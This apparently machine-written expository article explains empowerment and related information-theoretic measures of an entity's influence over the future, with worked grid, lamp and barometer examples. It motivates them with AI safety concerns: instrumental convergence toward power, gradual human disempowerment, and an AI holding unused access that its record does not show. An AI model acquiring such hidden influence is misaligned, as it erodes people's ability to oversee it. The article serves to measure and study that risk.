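# Empowerment and other goal-free measures of an entity's influence over the future

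## Influence, information and goals: the basic ideas

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an entity's actions can determine what happens later. It is the best known of a group of measures that quantify an entity's influence over the future regardless of what the entity wants. The entity can be anything whose actions have effects, such as a bacterium, a person, a company or an AI system.

Economists and AI researchers more often start from goals. They write down a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how good it is for the entity, and explain behaviour as an attempt to get a high score. This works well when someone knows the goal. But when an AI system learns its behaviour in training, nobody has written the goal down, and people who try to infer it from the behaviour may get it wrong. Part of the worry about such a system is that it could make changes people would be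 unable to undo, whatever its goal is.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons why AI safety needs a measure of power. The first is instrumental convergence, the tendency of optimal agents to acquire power under a wide range of objectives. If agents with very different goals all seek power, then a rise in an agent's power is a warning sign even to an observer who cannot guess its goal. The second is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand control to AI systems in many small, individually unremarkable steps. In this case, the measure should track how much power people keep.

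### States, actions and policies

Any such measure needs a model of what leads to what, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. For example, a robot might move around a plus-shaped grid of five cells, with one in the middle and one each to its north, south, east and west. The *state* is a full description of the modelled world at one moment. Here that is just the robot's position, so there are five states. The *actions* are four moves, one in each compass direction. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, for each present state and action. In this grid they are all 0 or 1, because a move always takes the robot to the neighbouring cell if there is one, and a move into a wall always leaves it where it was. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached its cell.

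A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always go north" and "roll a four-sided die to pick a direction" are both policies. Textbook versions of the model also attach a reward to states or moves, and a learning system searches for the policy that collects the most reward. A goal-free measure uses the same model without the reward.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version in which a human and a robot act at the same time and the next state depends on both actions. To work out what the human can do, they average over the robot's actions according to its policy, which makes the robot part of the human's surroundings. A robot that keeps a door shut therefore lowers the human's influence, even though the human has lost no strength or skill.

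The simplest score of influence, a count of available actions, is inadequate because different actions can have the same result. The robot in the plus-shaped grid always has four actions, but it has more control over its next position in the middle than at the tip of an arm, where three of the four moves run into a wall. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), give the extreme case, in which an agent has a hundred different actions but no control, because they all lead to the same perceived result. Counting possible results would credit the agent with differences that it did not make, since a single action can have several possible results by chance.

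### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Information theory deals with both problems. Its founding work is Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treats the sending of messages over noisy channels. The basic quantity is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable X:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

An outcome of probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits, which is large for rare outcomes, and entropy is the average of these contributions weighted by probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among four cells has 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, since always guessing heads is right 90% of the time. If the outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

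*Mutual information* is how many bits, on average, one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once we know X. If X is the robot's action and Y is its next position, then H(Y) measures how varied the results are, H(Y|X) is the part of that variety that comes from chance, and the difference is the part that comes from the choice of action.

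Mutual information is never negative (Murray, 2012, *Noisy channel coding*). It is also symmetric. It equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair (Ozgur, 2024, *Lecture 19*), and swapping X and Y does not change the result. We therefore cannot tell from mutual information alone which variable caused the other. For example, umbrellas carry information about rain but do not cause it.

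A *channel*, in this theory, is just a table of probabilities p(y|x): for each input, how likely each output is. The transition probabilities out of a single state form such a table, with actions as the inputs and next states as the outputs. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information between input and output, over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

### Three channels worked through

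When the robot is in the middle of the grid, its four moves lead with certainty to four different cells, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Y). This entropy is largest when the four cells are equally likely, which happens when the robot chooses each move with probability 1/4. The capacity is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

The same reasoning applies to every deterministic world. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives empowerment a minimum of zero bits, when actions do nothing, and a maximum of log₂ N bits, when the agent has perfect control over N distinguishable states. In the open grid that Klyubin and colleagues use, the agent has a fifth action, staying put, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

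At the northern tip, the robot still has four actions, but going south takes it back to the middle and the other three leave it where it is. The four actions have only two distinct results, so the capacity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The robot achieves the full bit if it goes south half the time, however it divides the other half among the other three moves. If it picks all four moves equally often, it goes south only a quarter of the time, and the mutual information drops to about 0.81 bits because the two results are no longer equally likely.

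For the effect of chance, take a two-way switch that should turn a lamp on or off but does the opposite 10% of the time. Suppose that someone flips it to each side equally often. The lamp is then on half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the position of the switch is still unsure about the lamp, by the entropy of a 90/10 coin:

H(Y|X) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

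The difference is about 0.53 bits, and no other way of using the switch gives more. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gets this value from the general formula for such a channel, 1 − H₂(f), where f is the failure rate and H₂(f) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability f.

A failure rate of one in ten thus reduces the capacity by almost half, because nobody can tell from the position of the switch alone which attempts failed. The capacity falls to zero at a failure rate of 50% but returns to a full bit at 100%, because a switch that always does the opposite is perfectly dependable for anyone who knows that it does. Capacity is higher when different actions lead more reliably to different results, regardless of which result is the right one.

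Fractions of a bit have an exact meaning only over many uses. MacKay's example is a disk drive that flips a tenth of the bits it stores, which gives it a capacity of 0.53 bits per stored bit. Because 1/2 is less than 0.53, two such drives can serve as one almost perfect drive, given clever coding over long enough stretches of data. A person who flips the switch only once can't use such coding, so for them 0.53 is more of a score than an amount of information they can reliably send. In worlds without chance this problem doesn't arise, and capacity is the logarithm of the number of different results the person can produce.

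Noise can also leave an entity with many actions but few that have dependable effects. Murray describes an imaginary typewriter with 27 keys, each of which prints its own character or either neighbouring character with equal probability. Its capacity is log₂ 9 bits, about 3.17. A typist who uses only every third key can send nine symbols without confusion, and the other 18 keys add nothing to the capacity.

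### What an entity could do and what it does

Mutual information depends on the channel and on how often each input occurs. Capacity is the maximum mutual information over all possible input distributions, so it depends only on the channel.

| Channel | Mutual information, all actions equally likely | Mutual information, always the same action | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, four results | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
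| Four actions, two results | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two-way switch, fails 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

Between those extremes, if a person flips the switch to "on" nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.21 bits. The zeros matter for AI because an entity can have a mutual information of zero and still be able to influence what happens. A robot that always goes north from the middle cell has a mutual information of zero between its actions and its next position, since neither ever varies, but its capacity is still 2 bits because it could have gone to any of the four arms. Similarly, if an AI system held the passwords to a bank's servers but had never used them, the record of its actions would contain no sign of that potential influence.

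*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most influence an entity could have from a state, from effective empowerment, the influence its actual policy has. Potential empowerment is a capacity, and it relies on what *Active Inference* (2026) calls the free choice assumption, that the agent can adopt any distribution over its actions. Pursuing an objective or having settled preferences narrows the range of distributions open to an agent. Capacity therefore overstates the likely influence of a system with stable, well-understood habits. An evaluator still has reason to look at capacity if they expect the habits to change or doubt that anyone has understood them.

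### Where goals come in

A *goal-free measure*, such as the capacity of the channel from actions to later states, has no goal, reward or utility in its formula. Computing it requires knowing what each action can lead to and which results to treat as different. A *goal-averaged measure* scores how well the entity could attain each of many possible goals and combines the scores. This requires the same information, plus a list of goals and some assumption about how the entity would pursue each one. A *goal-inferring* approach attributes a utility function to the entity because the function fits what the entity does or says it would choose. This requires a record of those choices and a theory of how goals lead to choices.

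In the plus-shaped grid, whether a goal-averaged score ranks cells the same way as capacity depends on the goals chosen. Capacity is 2 bits in the middle cell and 1 bit at the northern tip. Suppose the possible goals are "stand in this cell after the next move", one for each of the five cells, all weighted equally. From the middle, the robot can attain four of them (it cannot stay put), so the score is 0.8. From the northern tip, it can stay or return to the middle, so the score is 0.4, and the ranking agrees with capacity. If the only goal is to stand at the northern tip, both cells score 1, although their capacities still differ.

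An observer who infers goals would instead watch the robot return to the northern tip day after day and conclude that it prefers that cell. This conclusion may predict the robot's next move very well, but it leaves out the fact that three other arms lie one step from the middle.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a goal-averaged measure from Heitzig and Potham. For each goal on a list of candidates, this measure takes the probability that a person would attain the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay, and then combines the results over the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that goals are completely absent from empowerment.

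### Where the goal-free idea came from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *Empowerment* (2005). They objected that designers of adaptive systems had to invent a utility function for each task and machine, then adjust it case by case, and they looked to living things for a more general principle. Homeostasis, by which an organism keeps its temperature or sugar level within bounds, was close to what they wanted, but the variables kept steady differ between kinds of organism. They also thought that evolution would adapt organisms too slowly if death were its only signal, especially in small populations. They conjectured that some local signal, the same for every species, helps individuals survive.

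Their candidates were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. Each is specific to its owner, but all three give the owner more options. The psychologist J. J. Gibson had argued that animals see a place in terms of what it lets them perceive and do. *To afford or not to afford* (Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues, 2007) describes his concept of affordances as a link between the perceived value of things and the actions they make possible. A cruder version of the idea comes from the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players discovered that, other things being equal, it is better to have more "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

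Mobility has the defects of any count of actions, so Klyubin and colleagues used channel capacity instead. Gibson would probably have disliked this, since he rejected information theory as an account of perception. He argued that the world does not intend to communicate anything to an observer. Klyubin and colleagues replied that earlier work on control had used information theory without assuming any such intention.

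Klyubin and colleagues also had to decide when two results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand leaves the book in the same state as turning it with the right, though the two movements feel different. They counted only differences the agent itself can perceive. That suits a theory of animal behaviour, but someone worried about an AI system's effects on other people may well choose otherwise, since those effects matter whether or not the system can sense them.

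The purpose of the measure has also changed. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it as something for an agent to increase, which in effect means keeping its options open. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use it to describe how much influence a person has, and do not claim that it would be a safe objective for an AI system.

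## Empowerment: how much an entity's actions could determine the future

The robot in the plus-shaped grid had only one move to make, but many results take several steps. A person who wants to get through a locked door may have to fetch the key first. Klyubin and colleagues therefore defined empowerment over any number of steps n:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), starting from state s

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, such as "north, then east". Sₜ₊ₙ is the reading of the agent's sensor n steps after the start. In most of the examples below, the sensor shows the full state; the section "Where the entity ends and which outcomes count" discusses that choice. The starting state s is fixed because the same sequence can lead to different places from different starts. The distribution p(aⁿ) assigns a probability to each whole sequence, so the second action may depend on the first. The maximum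 is over all such distributions, which makes empowerment a channel capacity, the most information the later reading could give about which sequence the agent carried out.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the distribution that achieves the maximum a device for scoring a state. It is not a prediction of what the entity will do. *Active Inference* illustrates the difference with an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball could send it in many directions, even in front of an open goal, where everyone can predict the shot. The footballer's potential empowerment is high there, but their effective empowerment, which a later section covers, is low.

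### Counting the states within reach

In a deterministic world with discrete states, H(S|A) is zero for sequences just as it was for single moves, so n-step empowerment is log₂ of N, the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. The agent can achieve this capacity by picking one sequence that leads to each of the N states and giving each of these sequences a probability of 1/N.

A robot on a 5-by-5 grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. In two steps from the centre, it can end at the centre, the 4 cells next to it or the 8 cells two steps away. That makes 13 cells, and log₂ 13 is about 3.70 bits. From a corner, the walls leave only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 cells, or 2.58 bits.

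An even choice among the options falls short of the capacity here, as it does at the northern tip of the plus-shaped grid. Five of the 25 two-step sequences from the centre lead back to the centre, but only one leads to the cell two steps north, so an even choice among the 25 would give a mutual information of 3.54 bits. At the maximum, the five sequences that return to the centre have a total probability of 1/13, which can be divided among them in any way. Infinitely many distributions therefore achieve the maximum, which is another reason not to read any of them as a forecast.

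Suppose a fault makes the robot ignore its commands and move at random, with all five moves equally likely. After two steps from the centre, it could still be in any of the 13 cells, so a count of visited cells would not reveal the fault. The entropy of its position is also still 3.54 bits. But knowing the commands no longer reduces uncertainty about the position, so H(S|A) is also 3.54 bits and the mutual information is zero. This is true for any choice of commands, so empowerment is zero too.

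Partial faults give intermediate values. If a random move replaces one command in five, the one-step empowerment at the centre drops from 2.32 bits to about 1.37.

States can include more than the agent's position. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an unbounded grid and computed five-step empowerment around it. Far from the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Next to an immovable box, the value falls slightly, to 5.86 bits, because the box blocks some paths. Next to a box that the agent can push, it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then control the box's position as well as its own. The same formula gave all of these values, with no special term for the box. If the sensor leaves out the pushable box's position, the value is 5.93 bits everywhere.

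Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) found something similar when moves were partly random, in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. They used a standard test problem in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four places and drops them at another, and 20% of moves go in a random direction. Three-step empowerment was generally high in the centre and low in the corners. It was also higher where a passenger was waiting, and at the destination once the passenger was in the car, because the taxi could do something there that it couldn't do elsewhere. These places matter for delivering passengers, although the calculation included no reward for doing so.

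### Computing capacity when results are uncertain

Once chance enters, counting no longer works and someone has to find the maximising distribution. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves a first guess in small steps:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Compute how likely each result is overall, p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a).
3. Give each action a score for how far its own results differ from that overall mix: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)].
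4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the average score hardly changes.

The average score, weighted by the actions' probabilities, is the mutual information for the present distribution.

For example, suppose a robot has three buttons for a lamp. The first always turns it on, the second always turns it off, and the third turns it on or off at random. At the start, each button has a probability of 1/3, so the lamp is on half the time. The "on" button raises the probability that the lamp is on from 1/2 to 1, so its score is log₂ (1/0.5) = 1. The "off" button also scores 1. The random button produces the same mix of results as the three buttons overall, so its score is 0. Step 4 doubles the weight of the first two buttons and leaves the third alone, which changes the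 probabilities from 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 to 2/5, 2/5, 1/5.

| Round | "On" | "Off" | Random | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 bits |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 0.800 bits |
| 2 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 0.889 bits |
| 3 | 8/17 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 0.941 bits |
| 4 | 16/33 | 16/33 | 1/33 | 0.970 bits |

After ten rounds, the random button has a probability of 1/2049 and the mutual information is 0.9995 bits. The capacity is 1 bit. We can be sure of this from the first round, because the highest score in any round is an upper limit on the capacity, and here that score is 1.

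Jung and colleagues explain that skipping the search and assuming all actions are equally likely can badly underestimate an agent's empowerment. Suppose that an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, which makes the agent look almost powerless. Its capacity is one bit, since it can choose between the two states. Cases like this, where a single unusual action makes the difference, matter to anyone worried about what an AI system could do.

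Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation mainly because there are so many action sequences. With five actions, there are 25 two-step sequences but 9,765,625 ten-step sequences, and in the version of the algorithm that Jung and colleagues use, the computation per round grows with the square of that number. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a shortcut that keeps only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer sequences from them. It also introduces a method that tries only a sample of the sequences. In a deterministic world, a sample can miss states that the agent could reach but can't add any, so this method can only underestimate empowerment.

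### The 2005 evolution experiments

Klyubin and colleagues tested what happens when bodies survive based on their empowerment. Their two experiments took place on an unbounded grid with a signal source at the centre, and the signal's strength fell with the square of the distance from the source. An agent's sensor compared the signal at a set of nearby cells and reported which cell had the strongest, choosing at random if there was a tie.

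In the first experiment, the agent could stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and the sensor evolved. A sensor could sample up to 20 cells within a 21-by-21 square around the agent. Its fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a tiny penalty for each sampled cell. In each generation, the five best sensors each produced five offspring by randomly adding and deleting cells, and the five best of the parents and offspring survived. The researchers ran the evolution at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each, and took the best sensors for six starting positions.

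In the second experiment, the sensor was fixed and the agent's set of moves evolved. The sensor had 16 possible readings, which gave a rough direction to the source. The agent could have up to ten moves, each of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically.

| Starting position relative to the source | Best evolved sensor | Best evolved set of moves |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.32 bits | 4.00 bits |
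| (10, 0) | 4.32 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (10, 10) | 3.91 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (20, 0) | 3.25 bits | 2.81 bits |
| (20, 10) | 2.86 bits | 2.81 bits |
| (20, 20) | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |

A sensor with 20 readings can provide at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, and the best sensors reached this limit at the first two positions. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps, so the sensor limited its empowerment there. Near the source, the evolved sensors roughly measured the agent's displacement from it, and far away they measured the agent's direction.

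The moves showed a similar pattern. Near the source, four moves were enough to completely control all 16 readings. Further out, the agent couldn't travel far enough in four steps to change the direction much, and evolution reduced the set to two or three moves. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, empowerment reached 4 bits at all six positions. Repeated runs ended with different sets of moves but identical empowerment, so no single body was best by this measure.

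These experiments show that selection for empowerment is feasible and that it adapts an agent's sensors and actions to its environment. They do not test the conjecture behind the measure, that empowerment helps an organism survive, because no agent in them could starve or die. Klyubin and colleagues recognized that control is not always useful. They pointed out that an animal living in total darkness would keep its eyes under such selection if it could produce a flash and see it, whether or not the flash helped it.

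### Fixed sequences, reactive policies and whole trajectories

The 2005 definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing what happens. Real entities usually react to what they observe. A *closed-loop* definition lets each action depend on earlier observations, so it can capture control that the open-loop definition misses.

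Suppose a lamp's switch is equally likely to have normal or reversed wiring, and a robot learns which it has one step before using it. The final sensor reading shows only whether the lamp is on. If the robot must decide in advance whether to push the switch up or down, the lamp comes on half the time either way, so the robot's open-loop empowerment is zero. A robot that waits until it knows the wiring can reliably choose whether the lamp is on, which gives it 1 bit of control.

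Mutual information between actions and observations is no longer the right measure of influence when actions react to observations. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of a dealer who stacks random cards on a table while a robot waves left for each red card it sees and right for each black one. Anyone who later looks through the stack can work out every wave, so the mutual information grows by up to one bit per card, even though the robot has no effect on the cards.

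*Directed information* removes this problem by counting only what passes from actions to later observations. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) writes it as a sum over steps, which in simpler notation is:

I(A → O) = Σₙ I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | O₁, …, Oₙ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the next observation, given the earlier observations. In the card example, past waves don't reduce uncertainty about the next card, so every term is zero. If the actions don't depend on the observations, directed information equals ordinary mutual information. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information that any policy can produce.

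*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits this closed-loop version to Capdepuy and treats it as the proper starting point. It also allows separate time windows for actions and observations, so one could measure, for instance, how far an agent's actions this week could determine what it observes next month. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, the agent instead chooses a *skill*, a rule for reacting to each situation, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the choice of skill to a later state. In the example with uncertain wiring, the skills "make it light" and "make it dark" give the full bit.

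Empowerment also depends on whether we consider only the final state or the whole trajectory. From the centre of the 5-by-5 grid, two steps can end in 13 cells but can follow 25 different paths, so empowerment is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits over the trajectory and 3.70 bits for the endpoint. From a corner there are 11 paths, which gives 3.46 bits instead of 2.58. The trajectory value can never be lower, because the endpoint is part of the trajectory. On the full trajectory, the closed-loop value is at least as high as the open-loop value, because a fixed sequence of actions is one of the agent's possible policies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the closed-loop trajectory measure, the most inclusive form, to describe what a person could do, and report the total for the whole period rather than an average per step.

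The endpoint is usually the better measure of lasting influence, because the full trajectory also includes differences that have disappeared by the end. But an endpoint that records only whether a valve is shut would miss that someone opened it for an hour in between.

### The control an entity has and the control it believes it has

If the probabilities p(s|a) are the true probabilities of the environment, *Active Inference* calls the capacity *objective empowerment*. If they are the agent's own beliefs about what its actions do, it calls the capacity *subjective empowerment*. Someone who keeps adjusting a disconnected thermostat, believing it works, has subjective empowerment over the temperature but no objective empowerment. An AI system whose password also opens a second server, but which hasn't found this out, has objective empowerment over that server but no subjective empowerment.

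*Active Inference* gives the example of a small maze in which one arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, with the sides chosen at random. An agent that enters either arm stays there. The agent can also visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Before it has seen the cue, going left and going right have the same predicted results, an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and its subjective empowerment is 1 bit. If it enters an arm, all further actions have the same result and the value falls to zero. If it goes to the cue, it can then tell all three actions apart, and the value rises to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

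The agent gained control because the cue let it connect each action with a definite result, although nothing in the maze had moved. An observer who had known from the beginning where the cheese was would have computed 1.58 bits even then. So two people can use correct probabilities and still get different values for the same agent if one knows more about the present state.

For safety purposes, objective empowerment seems the better guide to what a system could bring about, while subjective empowerment may help predict what it will try. Low subjective empowerment is weak reassurance, because a system can close the gap between the two by exploring. According to *Active Inference*, the ideal measure would capture what an agent can actually do given both its errors and its preferences. The paper calls this true empowerment but has no working definition of it.

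### Infinite capacity in continuous worlds

Empowerment can be infinite when quantities such as position, speed and temperature can take any value in a range, rather than finitely many values as in a grid. Suppose a dial can set a room to any temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, and a perfect thermometer reads the result. The setting can have unlimited decimal places, so a person could encode an entire library in it. Empowerment is infinite however narrow the dial's range is, so it doesn't distinguish a lot of control over the temperature from very little.

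One remedy is a *noise floor*, a limit on how small a difference the sensor can detect. If the thermometer detects steps of 0.1 degrees, the dial has about 100 distinguishable settings, or 6.64 bits. With steps of 0.01 degrees, it has about 1,000, or 9.97 bits. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to their simulated systems for the same reason, and note that real robots already have such limits.

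Noise alone does not keep empowerment finite if actions can be arbitrarily large. A person who could set any temperature could space the settings far enough apart to remain distinguishable despite any amount of noise. Belikov notes that a system trained to maximise empowerment will learn to exploit this by taking larger actions. The second remedy is therefore to limit the range or *power* (the average squared size) of the actions. For a single action with power P and Gaussian noise of variance N, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits, which is 2 bits when P/N is 15 and 4 bits when P/N is 255.

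An agent with several directions of control has to divide its power between them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) first assumes that small changes to the actions have approximately proportional effects, then uses a standard method called water-filling, which gives power to the least noisy direction first and adds noisier ones only when the total power is large enough. Suppose two directions have noise variances of 1 and 4. If the total power is 3, all of it goes to the first direction, and the capacity is 1 bit. If the total is 5, the first direction gets 4 and the second gets 1, for a capacity of about 1.32 bits.

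These approximations can also be used for motion in continuous time. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) derives an efficient method for noisy linear systems and finds that stronger damping does not reduce empowerment to zero.

The third remedy drops the term that causes the problem, H(S|A). In a deterministic continuous world, this term becomes minus infinity, which makes the difference between the two entropies infinite. Daubt and Redder (2026) show in *C-STEP* that adding a small amount of noise, the same in every state, makes the capacity equal to the largest possible entropy of the next state minus a constant that depends only on the noise. They leave out the constant because it doesn't affect which states score highest. The remaining term is a *differential entropy*, the version of entropy for continuous variables, and its maximum is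 the logarithm of the volume that the agent can reach, which is the continuous counterpart of counting cells.

For example, a dial with a range of 5 degrees has 1 bit less than the 10-degree dial whether the thermometer works in tenths or hundredths of a degree, although the total for each dial depends on the thermometer. However, the logarithm of a volume depends on the unit of measurement and is negative for volumes below one unit. It can rank states within one model, but it can't be interpreted as a number of choices.

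Daubt and Redder tested their measure on a simulated drone that had to fly past an obstacle to a target. They multiplied the usual reward for getting close to the target by a term based on the volume the drone could reach without a collision. Over 100 map layouts, the drone succeeded 82% of the time when trained with the usual reward and 99% of the time when trained with the most cautious version of the new one, but with the new reward it took longer to clear the obstacle (7.63 seconds against 6.56). This suggests that reachable volume captures something useful about room for manoeuvre, though Daubt and Redder didn't compare their method with other safety methods or test for statistical significance.

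### The choice of horizon

The number of steps, or *horizon*, can change the result as much as anything in the world itself. On the 5-by-5 grid, the centre's advantage over a corner first grows and then disappears:

| Steps | Centre | Corner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 1.12 bits |
| 4 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 0.74 bits |
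| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 0 bits |

With a horizon of eight or more steps, the robot can reach every cell from every other cell, so empowerment is the same for all of them. A short horizon, however, leaves out everything that takes longer. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment was highest roughly where the average distance to all other cells was lowest. One-step empowerment can depend only on the walls around each cell.

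A short horizon can give a value of zero even for an agent that completely controls a later result. Belikov describes an environment in which nothing visible happens after the first of two actions, and the final reading depends on whether the two actions were the same or different. If the agent chooses each action at random, neither action alone provides any information about the reading that follows it, so the one-step values add up to zero. Together, the two actions completely determine the final reading, so their joint value is 1 bit. An evaluator who checked an AI system's actions one at a time would miss this kind of influence.

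Changing the horizon can also reverse which of two states is more empowered. Jung and colleagues compute empowerment in a small world with three states and two actions, and express it as an effective number of choices. One state is a dead end, with 1 effective choice at every horizon. In another, each action has its own certain result, which gives 2 effective choices whether the horizon is one step or five. In the remaining state, the results are partly random, and there are 1.71 effective choices over one step, 2.17 over two and 2.02 over five. This state is therefore less empowered than the one with certain results over one step, but more empowered over two or more.

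The dead end also shows why the search for a maximum matters more as the horizon grows. From the second state, a growing share of the possible sequences ends in the dead end. If all sequences are equally likely, the effective number of choices therefore falls from 2 to 1.14 over five steps. The maximising distribution puts no weight on the duplicate sequences, so the number stays at 2.

There is no general rule for choosing the horizon. Daubt and Redder set it to the longest time the vehicle could need to stop from full speed, because a shorter horizon would reveal little about danger and with a much longer one every sampled path might end in a collision. *The Geometry of Empowerment* replaces the sharp cut-off with a random time at which the state is examined. After each step, the process continues with probability γ, so a γ of 0.99 means looking about a hundred steps ahead on average. This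 smooths the dependence on the horizon, but someone still has to choose γ. For an AI system whose plans could take anywhere from seconds to months, computing empowerment at several horizons would be safer than relying on one.

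## Causal influence: measures that separate control from correlation

A low barometer reading helps predict a storm but doesn't cause one. Suppose air pressure is low on half of all days, the barometer always shows this correctly, and storms come on exactly the low-pressure days. The reading then has 1 bit of mutual information with the storm, the most a yes-or-no variable can have. But air pressure drives both, and pushing the needle down would not start a storm.

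Anyone who judges influence from records alone can mistake prediction for control. Suppose an AI system managing a shop's stock cuts its orders shortly before every drop in sales. It may be causing the drops by leaving shelves empty, or it may just be good at forecasting them. The mutual information between orders and sales is the same in both cases.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the storm example, one arrow runs from pressure to reading and another from pressure to storm. Each variable also has a *mechanism*, a table that gives the probability of each of its values for each combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the mechanisms gives the probability of any full set of values:

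p(pressure, reading, storm) = p(pressure) × p(reading | pressure) × p(storm | pressure)

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. To calculate the effect, we delete that variable's mechanism, insert the chosen value and leave the other mechanisms alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(x). When someone only observes a low reading, p(storm | reading = low) is 1. Pushing the needle to "low" doesn't change the pressure, which is still low on half of all days, so p(storm | do(reading = low)) is 1/2.

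In the grid worlds of the earlier sections, these two kinds of probability were equal because the robot's starting cell was fixed and nothing else influenced both its action and its next cell. In records of a system that reacts to its surroundings, the two probabilities can be very different.

### Transfer entropy

A popular measure for records over time is *transfer entropy*, which Schreiber introduced in 2000. It is the amount by which one process's past helps to predict another's next step, beyond what that other's own past already reveals:

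T(X→Y) = I(Yₜ ; past of X | past of Y)

Transfer entropy has a direction, unlike mutual information, but it uses only observed frequencies, so it doesn't solve the barometer problem. If each day's pressure is equally likely to be low or high, independent of earlier days, and a storm comes the day after each low reading and at no other time, the transfer entropy from reading to storm is one bit, even though the reading doesn't cause the storm.

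Transfer entropy can also be zero when the influence is as strong as possible. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes two processes, X and Y, that each copy the other's value at every step. One starts at 0 and the other at 1, so both alternate forever. Each process's own past perfectly predicts its next value, so the other's past adds nothing and transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Yet if someone changed X at any step, Y would change at the next.

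Ay and Polani compare this with two processes that don't affect each other, each inverting its own value at every step. Both cases produce identical records, so no formula that uses only the records can distinguish them.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, call the example somewhat unfair for this reason. They therefore let each copy go wrong with a small probability, which makes the two cases distinguishable in a long enough record. Their formulas give these values:

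| Copying errors | Transfer entropy from X to Y | Mutual information between X's value and Y's copy of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1% | 0.06 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.99 bits |
| None | 0 bits | 1 bit |

As the copying improves, X determines Y more completely, but transfer entropy falls because Y's next value becomes easier to predict from Y's own value two steps earlier, which has gone to X and come back.

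### The xor lamp

Transfer entropy also fails when two causes work only in combination. The lamp with uncertain wiring from the previous section is an example. Let X be the position of the switch, Z the wiring (0 for normal, 1 for reversed) and Y the lamp (1 for on). Then Y = X xor Z, so Y is 1 exactly when X and Z differ. Suppose X and Z are independent fair coins, flipped again at each step. Knowing only the switch position or only the wiring leaves the lamp at 50/50, but the two together determine it. So I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y) are zero, while I(X,Z;Y) is 1 bit. Transfer entropy from the switch to the lamp is also zero.

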